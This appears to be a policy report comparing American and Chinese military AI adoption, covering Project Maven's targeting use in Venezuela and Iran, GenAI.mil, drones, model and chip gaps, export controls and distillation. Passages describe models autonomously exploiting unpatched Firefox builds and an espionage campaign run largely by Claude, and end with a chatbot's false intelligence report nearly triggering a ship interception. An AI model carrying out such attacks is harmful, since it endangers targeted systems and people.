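Suppose a drone films a truck and a model labels it a missile launcher. On the same map, an analyst can see that a radar satellite detected a vehicle of that size there an hour earlier and that someone nearby was using a military radio. If the analyst confirms the target, Maven might rank a jet ten minutes away above a ship's missile that needs half an hour. The ranking doesn't check the identification, which still depends on the model's label and the analyst's judgement.

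Much of the benefit comes from the first step. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that people had been moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Connecting those systems may have saved as much time as the AI models did. This fits both American and Chinese specialists' complaints about data.

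Language models, a later addition, let users ask questions in ordinary English and can look for patterns in thousands of detections over time. An unnamed intelligence official, quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. The official gave no measurements that an outsider could check.

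The best public measurement comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with a targeting team of about 20 people. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, the team matched the performance of the American targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. AI doesn't account for the whole difference, because sensors and networks also improved in those twenty years. The exercises also lacked an enemy who was really trying to hide.

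Palantir has a prototype that can automate more of the targeting process. After talks with the company, Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that a person could approve a target and leave the system to connect the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targets and passed them on with a phone or tablet. Because a person still chooses each target, the prototype would probably not need the senior review that the Pentagon requires for autonomous weapons.

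### Who uses Maven and what it costs

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to reports that CSIS cites. James Mazol, a deputy to the Pentagon's technology chief, said at a conference that about 50,000 people used the system in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

Palantir says that the number of Maven users has doubled every six months for more than two years. At that rate, 20,000 users in May 2025 would have become about 50,000 in January and 127,000 in September, which roughly matches Mazol's figures. Most of the increase up to January came while Claude supplied Maven's language features under Anthropic's usage limits. Those limits may have ruled out some uses, but they didn't stop Maven from spreading quickly.

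Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that Maven is used by the Joint Staff, some NATO allies and every combatant command, the headquarters responsible for a region or type of mission. The Marine Corps expanded its licence on 1 October, according to Vincent's *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026). Mazol's user totals don't distinguish a targeting officer who works in Maven all day from a planner who opens the map once a week.

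In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Project Maven a "program of record" by the end of September. That status gives a programme its own place in the budget, so it no longer depends on money that offices find elsewhere. Maven, America's most successful military AI programme, began with work on drone video in 2017, so it has taken about nine years to get a permanent budget.

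The limit on Palantir's Maven contract rose above $1 billion in 2025. The Pentagon has also asked Congress for $2.3 billion in fiscal 2027 for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. The PLA's published AI contracts from 2023 and 2024 have a total stated value of $535.5 million, about half of Maven's contract limit. A contract limit isn't spending, and the Chinese total omits classified work, so the comparison can't show which military spends more on AI. But it suggests that the Pentagon is putting large sums into one system it already uses, while the PLA's published contracts are spread over thousands of small projects.

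Maven is supposed to become part of a larger network, still far from finished, that links the sensors and weapons of all the armed forces. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the work and had not set concrete goals or tracked progress towards them. It also found duplicated effort and restrictive data rules.

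Officials acknowledge other gaps. Mazol called computing power one of the department's biggest challenges, because the department can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres. The Pentagon wants Congress to fund government-owned centres under a programme called AI Arsenal. Stanley said the department was "really good" at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its supply data back to manufacturers. In a months-long war with China, the department would need to know which missiles were running out.

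### AI in Venezuela and Iran

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Almost everything known about the use of AI in that operation comes from anonymous sources. Two people told Axios that the military used Claude both in preparing for the raid and during it, but Axios could not confirm what Claude did. The military had previously used Claude to analyse satellite images and intelligence.

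Other sources told The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by To Vima, that the military used Claude through Palantir's software. The Pentagon declined to comment. According to another account, excerpted on the blog skybrian, Claude was on the screens of officials monitoring the raid. It might have been summarising incoming reports at headquarters, a much smaller role than directing the operation.

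The closest thing to official confirmation came from Emil Michael on a podcast two months later. He said that after the raid he began to worry that the software might stop working in "the next fight like this one" (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). His worry makes sense only if commanders had come to rely on Claude. But Michael was also defending the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, so he had a reason to stress the danger of that reliance.

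Officials have said much more about Iran. The American air campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February. In a video released on 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded it, said AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that people would always decide what to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he named no system. In April, Cooper said he had met teams who used AI every day, according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026).

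In September, Stanley named the system as Maven and said it had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said Maven had identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons. Commanders relied on the system for weeks in a large war, which is strong evidence of regular use.

Anonymous sources gave more detail. The Washington Post's sources, in a report excerpted on skybrian, said that while the strikes were being planned, Maven and Claude suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. One source said the tools allowed battle planning that had taken weeks to happen in real time. Five people said that Israel's military was also using Maven, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

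No official appears to have described Claude's part in the Iran campaign on the record. By August, Pentagon officials said that Maven no longer used Anthropic's tools, which implies that it once had. In November, Iran publicly accused the United States of using both Maven and Claude against it, as International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026) reports. The accusation matches the earlier press reports but may be based on them.

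The software's effect is harder to measure. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. The average over the 38 days was about 340 a day. Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets in advance, so that day is a poor measure of how fast Maven finds new ones. The number of strikes also depends on the supply of aircraft and missiles and on the enemy's defenses, and it doesn't show how many targets were the right ones.

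The military could learn more by comparing the time from detection to strike for similar targets with and without Maven. Even a good result might not carry over to a war with China, because the PLA has prepared to blind American satellites and jam the links that Maven depends on, which Iran had little ability to do.

### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI office assistants, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Officials have promoted using it to draft the many reports the Pentagon must send Congress, according to Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*.

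GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, grew from 80,000 users at launch to 1.5 million in June, according to Constantin (2026) in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. The official count in May was more than 1.3 million. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reports almost 1.7 million users by July.

These figures are easy to misread. The May count includes everyone who had ever used the site, even someone who tried it once in December and never came back, so it can only rise, even if most people stop using the product. Constantin describes the 1.5 million as daily users, but that is hard to believe because the official total of people who had ever used the site was only slightly lower a month earlier. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) gave an even higher figure in February, describing the site as "used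 by 3 million" people, which is roughly the number of staff who were allowed to use it.

Live in the Future's *Anthropic Was the Only AI on the Pentagon's Classified Networks* offers a rough check on how much each person uses the site. The Pentagon said that users had entered "tens of millions" of prompts by May. If that means 20 to 80 million, then 1.3 million users over about 100 working days each entered an average of 0.15 to 0.6 prompts a day, or about one to three a week. This estimate is probably too low, because most users joined partway through. If they had access for half the period on average, the range doubles to 0.3 to 1.2 prompts a day. That is still light use for an average member of staff, although a smaller group could be using the site constantly.

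Figures from September suggest that GenAI.mil has a group of regular users. The best available number is about half a million "power users", reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). "Power user" has no standard meaning, but half a million would be about one in six of the Pentagon's three million staff. A top official also said that more than 2 million people had used the site in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). If both figures are right, about a quarter of that week's users relied on it heavily.

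GenAI.mil is therefore in regular, large-scale use, and no comparable use by the PLA is publicly known. But, as with DeepSeek in Chinese cities, these counts don't show whether staff work better or faster.

On GenAI.mil, adoption can lag months behind an announcement. OpenAI announced on 9 February that ChatGPT was coming to the site, and some newspapers wrote as if it had already arrived. Staff got it on 31 August, together with xAI's Grok, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The wait of nearly seven months was far longer than the 30 days that Hegseth's strategy allows for new models. A dispute over usage limits probably didn't cause the delay, because OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms by the end of February.

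### Drones

Replicator, the Pentagon's best-known attempt to field autonomous drones quickly, fell well short of its goal. The plan, announced in August 2023, was to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, largely to offset China's greater numbers of ships and missiles. By the deadline it had reportedly delivered hundreds. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that some of the drones were unreliable, while others were too expensive or too slow to build in large numbers. The Pentagon also had trouble finding software that could control many drones from different manufacturers at once, and none of these problems came from an AI company's usage policy.

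In late 2025 the Pentagon announced that it would spend about $1 billion on a newer programme, Drone Dominance, to buy tens of thousands of small attack drones in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. Because soldiers steer most drones of this type themselves, the programme will be a better measure of American manufacturing than of AI. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon also asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems of all kinds, most of it for aircraft.

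American forces used a new drone, LUCAS, in the first strikes on Iran (Simkins, 2026, *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*). LUCAS, which engineers copied from Iran's Shahed-136, flies into its target and explodes. Its use in combat puts it ahead of most of the Chinese drones seen at parades and air shows. But the Shahed-136 mostly flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch, so LUCAS may need little AI. The Chinese TB-001 may also need little AI for its flights around Japan and Taiwan.

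American researchers have tested large swarms for a decade. In October 2016, three Navy jets released 103 Perdix microdrones over California, and the drones coordinated their own flight. In 2021, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran an experiment at Fort Campbell in which one person supervised more than 100 drones and ground robots. The United States had the basic technology years before the broadcast of a similar Chinese test, in which one soldier could control more than 200 drones, but it still hasn't visibly put large swarms into regular use. So China may also need years to turn its prototypes into equipment that ordinary units can use.

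### The seven projects and the renamed AI office

Hegseth wanted the seven pace-setting projects in his January 2026 strategy to produce their first demonstrations by July. GenAI.mil has clearly done so. There is some evidence that Enterprise Agents, which is meant to spread AI agents in office work, has too. The Pentagon said in May that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil, though many of these may be little more than saved instructions for a routine task.

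Agent Network, which is meant to help manage battles, is at an earlier stage. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) reports that it has started the project with the Indo-Pacific Command, which would lead US forces in a war with China. The office plans to deploy the first targeting agents within the project's first year, so the system is a prototype at most. The choice of command suggests that the Pentagon expects to need it in the Indo-Pacific.

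Much less information is public about the other projects. The CDAO describes Ender's Foundry, Open Arsenal and Project Grant by their aims. Its description of Open Arsenal, for instance, does not name any weapon the project has produced. Swarm Forge, the project most relevant to a comparison with Chinese drones, does not appear to have published any results. The projects' monthly progress reports presumably contain more than the Pentagon has released.

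The CDAO, the office in charge of much of this work, was moved and renamed within 15 months. Feinberg placed it under Michael in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that it took its new name on 13 November 2026, and that Stanley said the name showed the department had "moved beyond experimental prototypes".

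In an executive order of 29 September, President Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". The order gives both terms the same meaning, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), so the office's new name doesn't refer to the hypothetical superintelligence that some researchers fear. Existing programmes and contracts continue as before.

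But outsiders now have less information about the office. Its website used to list its senior officials and now names only Stanley and his deputy. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that spokespersons would not confirm who runs the Maven programme. An anonymous source said that Colonel Molly Solsbury, whose appointment became public in August, no longer runs it. If the Pentagon keeps publishing less, the American side of any comparison with China will also get harder to check.

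### Civil government

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued two memoranda setting rules for civilian agencies. Under the first, which covers the use of AI, agencies must remove obstacles to adoption, appoint a chief AI officer and publish a strategy. It also keeps some safeguards for AI systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them and provide human oversight. Agencies had a year to meet these requirements and must stop any use that does not comply, unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

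The second memorandum, on purchasing, directs agencies to prefer American products and avoid depending on one supplier. It also bars suppliers from training their public models on the government's private data without consent. Neither memorandum applies to national security systems, which include the military's most sensitive AI.

AI companies then offered the government very low prices. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to supply federal agencies for $1 for a year. Google charged 47 cents per agency, and xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months. The companies presumably hoped that agencies would keep paying after the discounts ended. Cost was no longer a reason not to try a model, but agencies still had to approve the software, connect it to their records and train their staff. Agencies that chose Claude had to stop using it six months later, when Trump's ban took effect.

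Federal agencies also publish an annual inventory of the ways they use AI. In December 2024, 37 agencies listed more than 1,700 uses. The Government Accountability Office found that uses at 11 agencies almost doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose from 32 to 282. Civilian adoption was therefore already growing fast under the previous administration's stricter rules, before the 2025 memoranda and the discounts.

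An entry in the inventory can be a chatbot for thousands of employees or an experiment that three people are still developing. The inventory also excludes the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Like the reports of DeepSeek installations, it shows the number of systems but not the work they do. However, it is published regularly, and China's government doesn't appear to publish an equivalent.

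### Who is ahead in what

Analysts who spoke to Defense News in April generally thought the United States led in military AI overall, but one analyst in Taiwan said China might have overtaken it in AI for drone swarms.

The first judgement has strong support. Maven has more than 100,000 users, and commanders have relied on it in a war, while RAND researchers found no concrete examples of China using AI to speed up combat decisions. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that operational experience was one of the biggest differences between the two militaries and that the US had gained more of it in Venezuela and Iran. The main reason for caution is Chinese secrecy. Another is that Chinese official media have described at least one system on a ship in service, an algorithm meant to reveal blind spots in the air defences of the frigate *Qinzhou*.

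A Chinese lead in drone swarms is plausible, given the Chinese tests broadcast in 2026, the PLA's request to control more than 80 aircraft at once, China's huge commercial drone industry and Replicator's failure to meet its target. But the tests used prototypes, and neither country is known to use large swarms regularly.

This evidence does not show which country is adopting AI faster. Maven's users doubled in about eight months, and GenAI.mil grew from 80,000 users to more than a million in half a year, but there are no comparable Chinese figures. The PLA's use of AI could be growing faster from a lower starting point, but the available evidence gives no particular reason to think so. In the table, "ahead" refers to adoption, not model quality, and the last column gives the confidence in that judgement.

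| Kind of use | China: furthest stage | United States: furthest stage | Who seems ahead | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting and decision support | Mostly requests and prototypes | Regular use, including in war | United States | Medium to high |
| Office assistants for the military | Request, with use likely | Regular use by about half a million people | United States | Medium |
| Large drone swarms | Prototype | Prototype | Possibly China | Low |
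| Other drones | Regular use for reconnaissance, with little proof of AI | Combat use, with little proof of AI | Unclear | Low |
| Cyber operations | Regular use by state-linked hackers | Experimental use of Mythos on foreign networks | Unclear | Low |
| Civil administration | Regular use in some cities | Regular use in some agencies | Unclear | Low |
| Domestic surveillance | Regular use across the country | Narrower use, such as face checks at borders | China | High |

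## Who has the better models and chips, and how much does it matter?

The best American AI models are roughly half a year ahead of the best Chinese ones, and the United States has seven to nine times as much AI computing power. How much these advantages help the American military depends on the task. A lead of a few months can be valuable for finding software flaws, but it matters little in a war fought with cheap drones.

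### The gap in models

A six-month gap means that the best Chinese model now performs about as well as the best American model did six months ago. To estimate it, evaluators first have to put all the models on one scale. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrows a method from school exams. It assumes that a model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

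*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*))

and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the test results. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that every 200 points triple a model's odds of success.

In May 2026 CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, a score of 800, compared with 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93 percent of the tasks on which DeepSeek's model has an even chance. DeepSeek's model did about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, and CAISI estimated the same gap.

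Converting scores into months is inexact, because new models arrive at irregular intervals and two models seldom have the same score. The blogger scaling01 describes three methods in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* An evaluator can count from the release of the American model that scored just above the Chinese one, which makes the gap look shorter, or from the one that scored just below, which makes it look longer. The evaluator can also draw trend lines through both countries' scores and measure the distance between them.

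The Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October on a cybersecurity index from the research organisation Epoch AI, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-5.5, from April, scored 162 and GPT-5.4, from March, scored 157, so GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind. Some estimates of the gap depend more on how it is measured. In 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, on Epoch AI's general index. But Epoch AI also found that the leading score rises by about 14 points a year, and at that pace an 8-point gain takes about seven months.

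The UK's AI Security Institute tracks the gap in offensive cyber work, most recently in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Its estimate and the main others are close together:

| Evaluator | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability of American and Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | General ability, May 2026 | About 8 months |
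| AISI | Cyberattacks, open-weight and closed models, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Cybersecurity, open-weight and closed models, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The last two rows only approximate the gap between the countries, because a Chinese company could have a stronger model that it keeps closed. None of the estimates covers unreleased models.

News reports often give the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage, which can be misleading. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent. In June, Bloomberg Intelligence measured 6 percent and called that a record low, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state newspaper China Daily reported another record low, of about 3 percent, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These figures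 can't all come from the same measure, since 6 percent would not be a record low two months after 2.7 percent.

The gap between models also looks smaller on tests where every leading model scores near the top. On a well-known set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a programming test that CAISI keeps secret, they scored 44 and 78. On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model was only about two months behind. CAISI is part of the US government, which would like to see an American lead, but it committed to its tests before it knew the results.

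Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 caused similar confusion in July. After it beat the best American models in a ranking for website design, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead. Five days later, British and American government evaluators published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

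Moonshot then improved quickly. In AISI's simulated attacks on computer networks, its October model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performs about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June. But American models also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the best American models in July, never did. A few months of progress can therefore be the difference between always failing at a task and always succeeding.

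### The gap in chips

The American lead in chips is much larger. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) compare the two countries' leading chip designers. Huawei's best AI chip of 2026 is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300 and half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei will also make fewer AI chips this year, about 1.5 million compared with Nvidia's roughly 6 million. Given the differences in both speed and volume, Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

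Much of the difference comes from manufacturing. American export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer can't pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's manufacturer in Taiwan. Huawei plans to compensate by linking 8,192 chips into one system, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, but it is harder to keep communication fast between so many chips. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to still be about four years behind in 2030.

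Researchers compare total computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would do the same work. The conversion is rough. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) count one of Huawei's older chips as 0.76 of an H100, yet Somala and Bye rate the newer flagship at only half, probably because a chip's relative speed depends on the type of calculation.

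Cottier and Bye used satellite images to study Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, probably one of China's largest. They estimated how much power the buildings can use from the size and number of the cooling units, then used that to estimate how many chips the buildings hold. Their estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents (plausible range 36,000 to 141,000), about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

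National totals are less lopsided, because China also has many American chips. The United States has received about 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, and China about 10 percent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That ratio of about seven to one matches the one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one.

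Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, so a count of chips inside China understates what they can use. A South China Morning Post report, summarised in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), put this rented capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than twelve times what Horinger has.

### How the PLA benefits from American technology

American chips can reach the PLA directly or be used to train Chinese models that the PLA then adopts. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, finds evidence of both. The PLA procurement requests that CSET collected include requests for US-designed chips, some of them export-controlled. This contradicts Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has repeatedly said that the Chinese military isn't interested in his company's products. Bresnick found no sign that American companies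 supply the PLA, and thinks that distributors probably do. Banned American chips do reach China, and trade data suggest that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth through Malaysia alone, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

DeepSeek is the main example of the indirect route. It trains its models on American hardware, and they appear repeatedly in the PLA's requests.

The PLA can also benefit from American models through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). In July 2026, a Reuters investigation by Baptista reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents and found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train Chinese systems for defence purposes. The researchers' own publications are good evidence that they did this work, but not that any military unit uses the resulting systems.

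For example, a military laboratory could use distillation to build software that turns intercepted radio messages into short reports. Its researchers would write 50,000 imaginary messages, have an American model summarise each one, and train a small open-weight model on the messages and summaries. The small model would learn to write similar summaries and could run on the laboratory's own computers, where the American company couldn't monitor or stop its use.

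A model trained this way can acquire much of its teacher's skill at the chosen task, along with the teacher's mistakes. It doesn't receive the teacher's parameters, and it learns little about tasks the researchers never asked about. If the teacher refuses a request, there is no answer to copy. Distillation also can't supply secret data that the teacher never had, such as recordings of American submarines, and it doesn't provide the chips needed to run a model for thousands of users. It can therefore help a developer follow a leader at low cost, but it does less to help the developer overtake one.

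Distillation partly supports Emil Michael's complaint about unequal restraint. Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons restricted the Pentagon, which had signed a contract, but has no practical effect on a copy of Claude trained secretly in China. However, letting the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons would do nothing to stop the copying.

### The dispute over export controls

The Trump administration relaxed its chip controls enough to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The H200 is about twice as fast as Huawei's best chip, on Somala and Bye's figures, but Chinese companies have bought few. As of June, Beijing had not approved imports, although officials were reportedly considering them for advanced research. Beijing had also told data centres to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. In September, *AI Hardware Split as China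 Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reported that Chinese buyers were avoiding American chips even where licences existed.

American policy became stricter in November, when the government and AI companies moved at once against smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres outside China, and distillation (Parekh, 2026, in the technology newsletter *AI*). The rented chips may matter most. Before the change, the forecast summarised by ServerNews put Chinese companies' rented capacity at 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. The new measures could widen the gap between American and Chinese models to as much as nine months, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, though this forecast depends on enforcement.

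Bresnick argues that export controls slow the PLA. Combining data from many sensors, running language models and helping commanders make decisions all require advanced chips, and China can't make enough of them. Bresnick doesn't expect controls to stop Chinese military AI, because smugglers will evade them and software that recognises objects in pictures often runs on ordinary chips. Bresnick calls the controls a "delaying tactic" that is useful if the Pentagon uses the time well.

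Opponents of the controls reply that they push China to become self-sufficient, after which the United States will have lost the sales and the leverage. Bresnick answers that Beijing decided more than a decade ago to end its dependence on foreign chips. Beijing knows that Washington could cut off supplies at any time, so it will keep subsidising its own industry however many chips Nvidia sells this year.

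That answer is convincing about the government's subsidies but less so about Chinese companies. If they can't get Nvidia's chips, they have to buy Huawei's, and their engineers will write software for Huawei's systems and report the systems' faults. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. For now, though, Huawei's output is limited by its production capacity, so more orders can't quickly raise it. Controls on chipmaking machines keep that capacity low. Over the next few years, the controls probably slow China more than they help it. The balance could change in the 2030s if China learns to make its own advanced lithography machines.

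The chip shortage may affect the PLA less than it affects Chinese companies. The stated value of the PLA's published AI contracts for 2023 and 2024 is less than a fifth of the value of the chips that apparently passed through Malaysia. A military laboratory that needs a few hundred chips can use smuggled ones or get priority for Huawei's. Export controls are therefore more likely to hold the PLA back by weakening the commercial models it adopts than by leaving it without chips.

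### Whether better models make a stronger military

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, set out adoption-capacity theory, which explains why some armed forces benefit from an innovation and others don't. Adoption depends partly on how much each unit costs and whether civilian industry already makes something similar, and partly on how much an organisation has to change. Armed forces that experiment and define their purpose broadly find change easier than old organisations attached to one way of fighting. Britain's navy pioneered the aircraft carrier, for example, but the American and Japanese navies went further in reorganising their fleets around it.

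China and the United States can both afford most military AI, so under the theory, organisation matters more than money. The PLA has little combat experience and trouble delegating decisions. The American military has more experience, but its long success with carriers and crewed jets may make it slow to shift money to cheap drones.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a technology with many uses, such as electricity, brings the most power to the country that spreads it most widely through its economy, even if another country invented it. Spreading it takes decades and many ordinary engineers. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States gained more by spreading machine tools and mass production across its industries.

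Ding's theory can make China look more or less dangerous. Chinese developers are competing on things other than having the strongest model, partly because they lack chips and partly because of Beijing's priorities, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. If spreading AI matters most, as Ding's theory implies, they may be competing on the right things. But Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading technologies than at inventing them. His evidence concerns economic growth over decades, so it is an imperfect guide to a war in the next few years.

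Chips affect how widely a country can use AI, because every running copy of a model needs computing power. Parrack argues that America's advantage in chips will let it run more AI workers in its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces. But the Pentagon is short of computing power for classified data, which limits how much of that advantage it can use.

### Finding software flaws

Having the strongest model matters a great deal in finding security flaws. The side that first discovers a flaw can repair its own systems or break into its rival's before the rival knows the flaw exists. Officials who feared losing Mythos at the National Security Agency were worried about this kind of advantage. A second-best model is much less useful if it finds only flaws the other side has already fixed.

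But the advantage also depends on how quickly patches spread, so Ding's point about spreading a technology applies here too. In a test described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 used Firefox patches that had not yet reached users to work out how to attack the unpatched versions. It broke into six recent versions for about $1,000 each, without human help, by building web pages that could read a visitor's files. The researchers could not do the same with Chrome. A model six months behind the best is therefore dangerous to anyone who is slow to install patches. If an American model finds a flaw in January but military bases don't install the patch until June, the United States has wasted most of its lead.

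Under Horowitz's theory, money is no obstacle at $1,000 an attack. Organisation matters more, because an agency needs skilled operators, good tools and quick decisions about targets. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that the danger comes from the whole system built around a model, and that testing the model alone understates it. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the government, so it has an interest in raising the alarm, but the technical point is reasonable. A somewhat weaker model with better tools may do more damage than a stronger one that its owner barely uses.

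Having the best models also gives a country less of an advantage if its rival can secretly use them. In late 2025, Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign that its model Claude had carried out almost entirely by itself, and attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state.

### Drones

Having the best language model is much less of an advantage with small attack drones. A drone that recognises tanks needs a small vision program, a cheap chip and good training pictures. Suppose one side has 1,000 drones that correctly identify 95 percent of their targets, and the other has 2,000 that identify 85 percent. If everything else is equal, the first side makes 950 correct identifications and the second makes 1,700. Building more drones would help the first side far more than raising its accuracy from 95 to 99 percent.

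Adoption-capacity theory predicts that such drones will spread quickly, because each one is cheap and civilian factories already make most of the parts. This favours China, whose commercial drone industry is enormous and whose military has asked for large numbers of small, cheap drones. China also has the widespread practical skills among engineers and factory workers that Ding considers decisive. A better language model would not have solved most of the problems that held back the Pentagon's Replicator programme.

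Software still matters because a drone that can find its target alone after jamming cuts it off from its pilot is worth more than several that crash or turn back. That ability depends on sensors, training data from realistic conditions and software small enough to run on board, so a lead in frontier models helps only indirectly, for instance by helping programmers work faster. Armies also have to change to use drones well, because they need units that can repair them, replace heavy losses and adjust to new jamming within days. The PLA has never had to make those adjustments against an enemy.

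## Does faster deployment with fewer checks bring an advantage?

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September, revealed that the intelligence was false and that the mistake came from a chatbot.

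The incident shows what can happen when a military uses AI with weak checks, but it doesn't establish whether faster deployment is an advantage overall. AI saves armed forces a lot of time on some tasks, and people made similar mistakes long before militaries used AI. Dropping a check helps if the check rarely finds serious problems or takes far longer than necessary. Otherwise, the military gets the tool sooner but discovers its faults in combat.

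### How the false report got so far

The table follows CNN's account as retold by Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

| Stage | What happened | Did a check work? |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. It combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. | No |
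| Analyst's review | The analyst accepted the answer. | No |
| Writing | The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. | No, and the error became harder to see |
| Circulation | The report spread within the military. | No |
| Planning | Forces prepared to intercept the ship, and aircraft took off. | No |
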